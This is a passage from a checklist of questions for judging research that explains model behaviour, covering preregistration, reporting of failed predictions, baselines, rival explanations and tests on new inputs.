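2. Which categories, layers, prompts, models and measures did the researchers try, including those they dropped, and how many tests did they run?
3. What did they fix before seeing the test data, and can a reader verify the date?
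4. Which result would have refuted the explanation, and which rivals predicted something different?
5. How did every registered prediction come out, including those that failed or that the researchers could not score, and where did they depart from the plan?
6. How well does the explanation fit on its own, with what uncertainty, and how do null models and simple baselines score?
7. Which other explanations fit about as well?
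8. On which new inputs, model versions or interventions did the researchers test the explanation, and had they used any of these to develop their tools?
9. Which findings are exploratory, and does the abstract say so?
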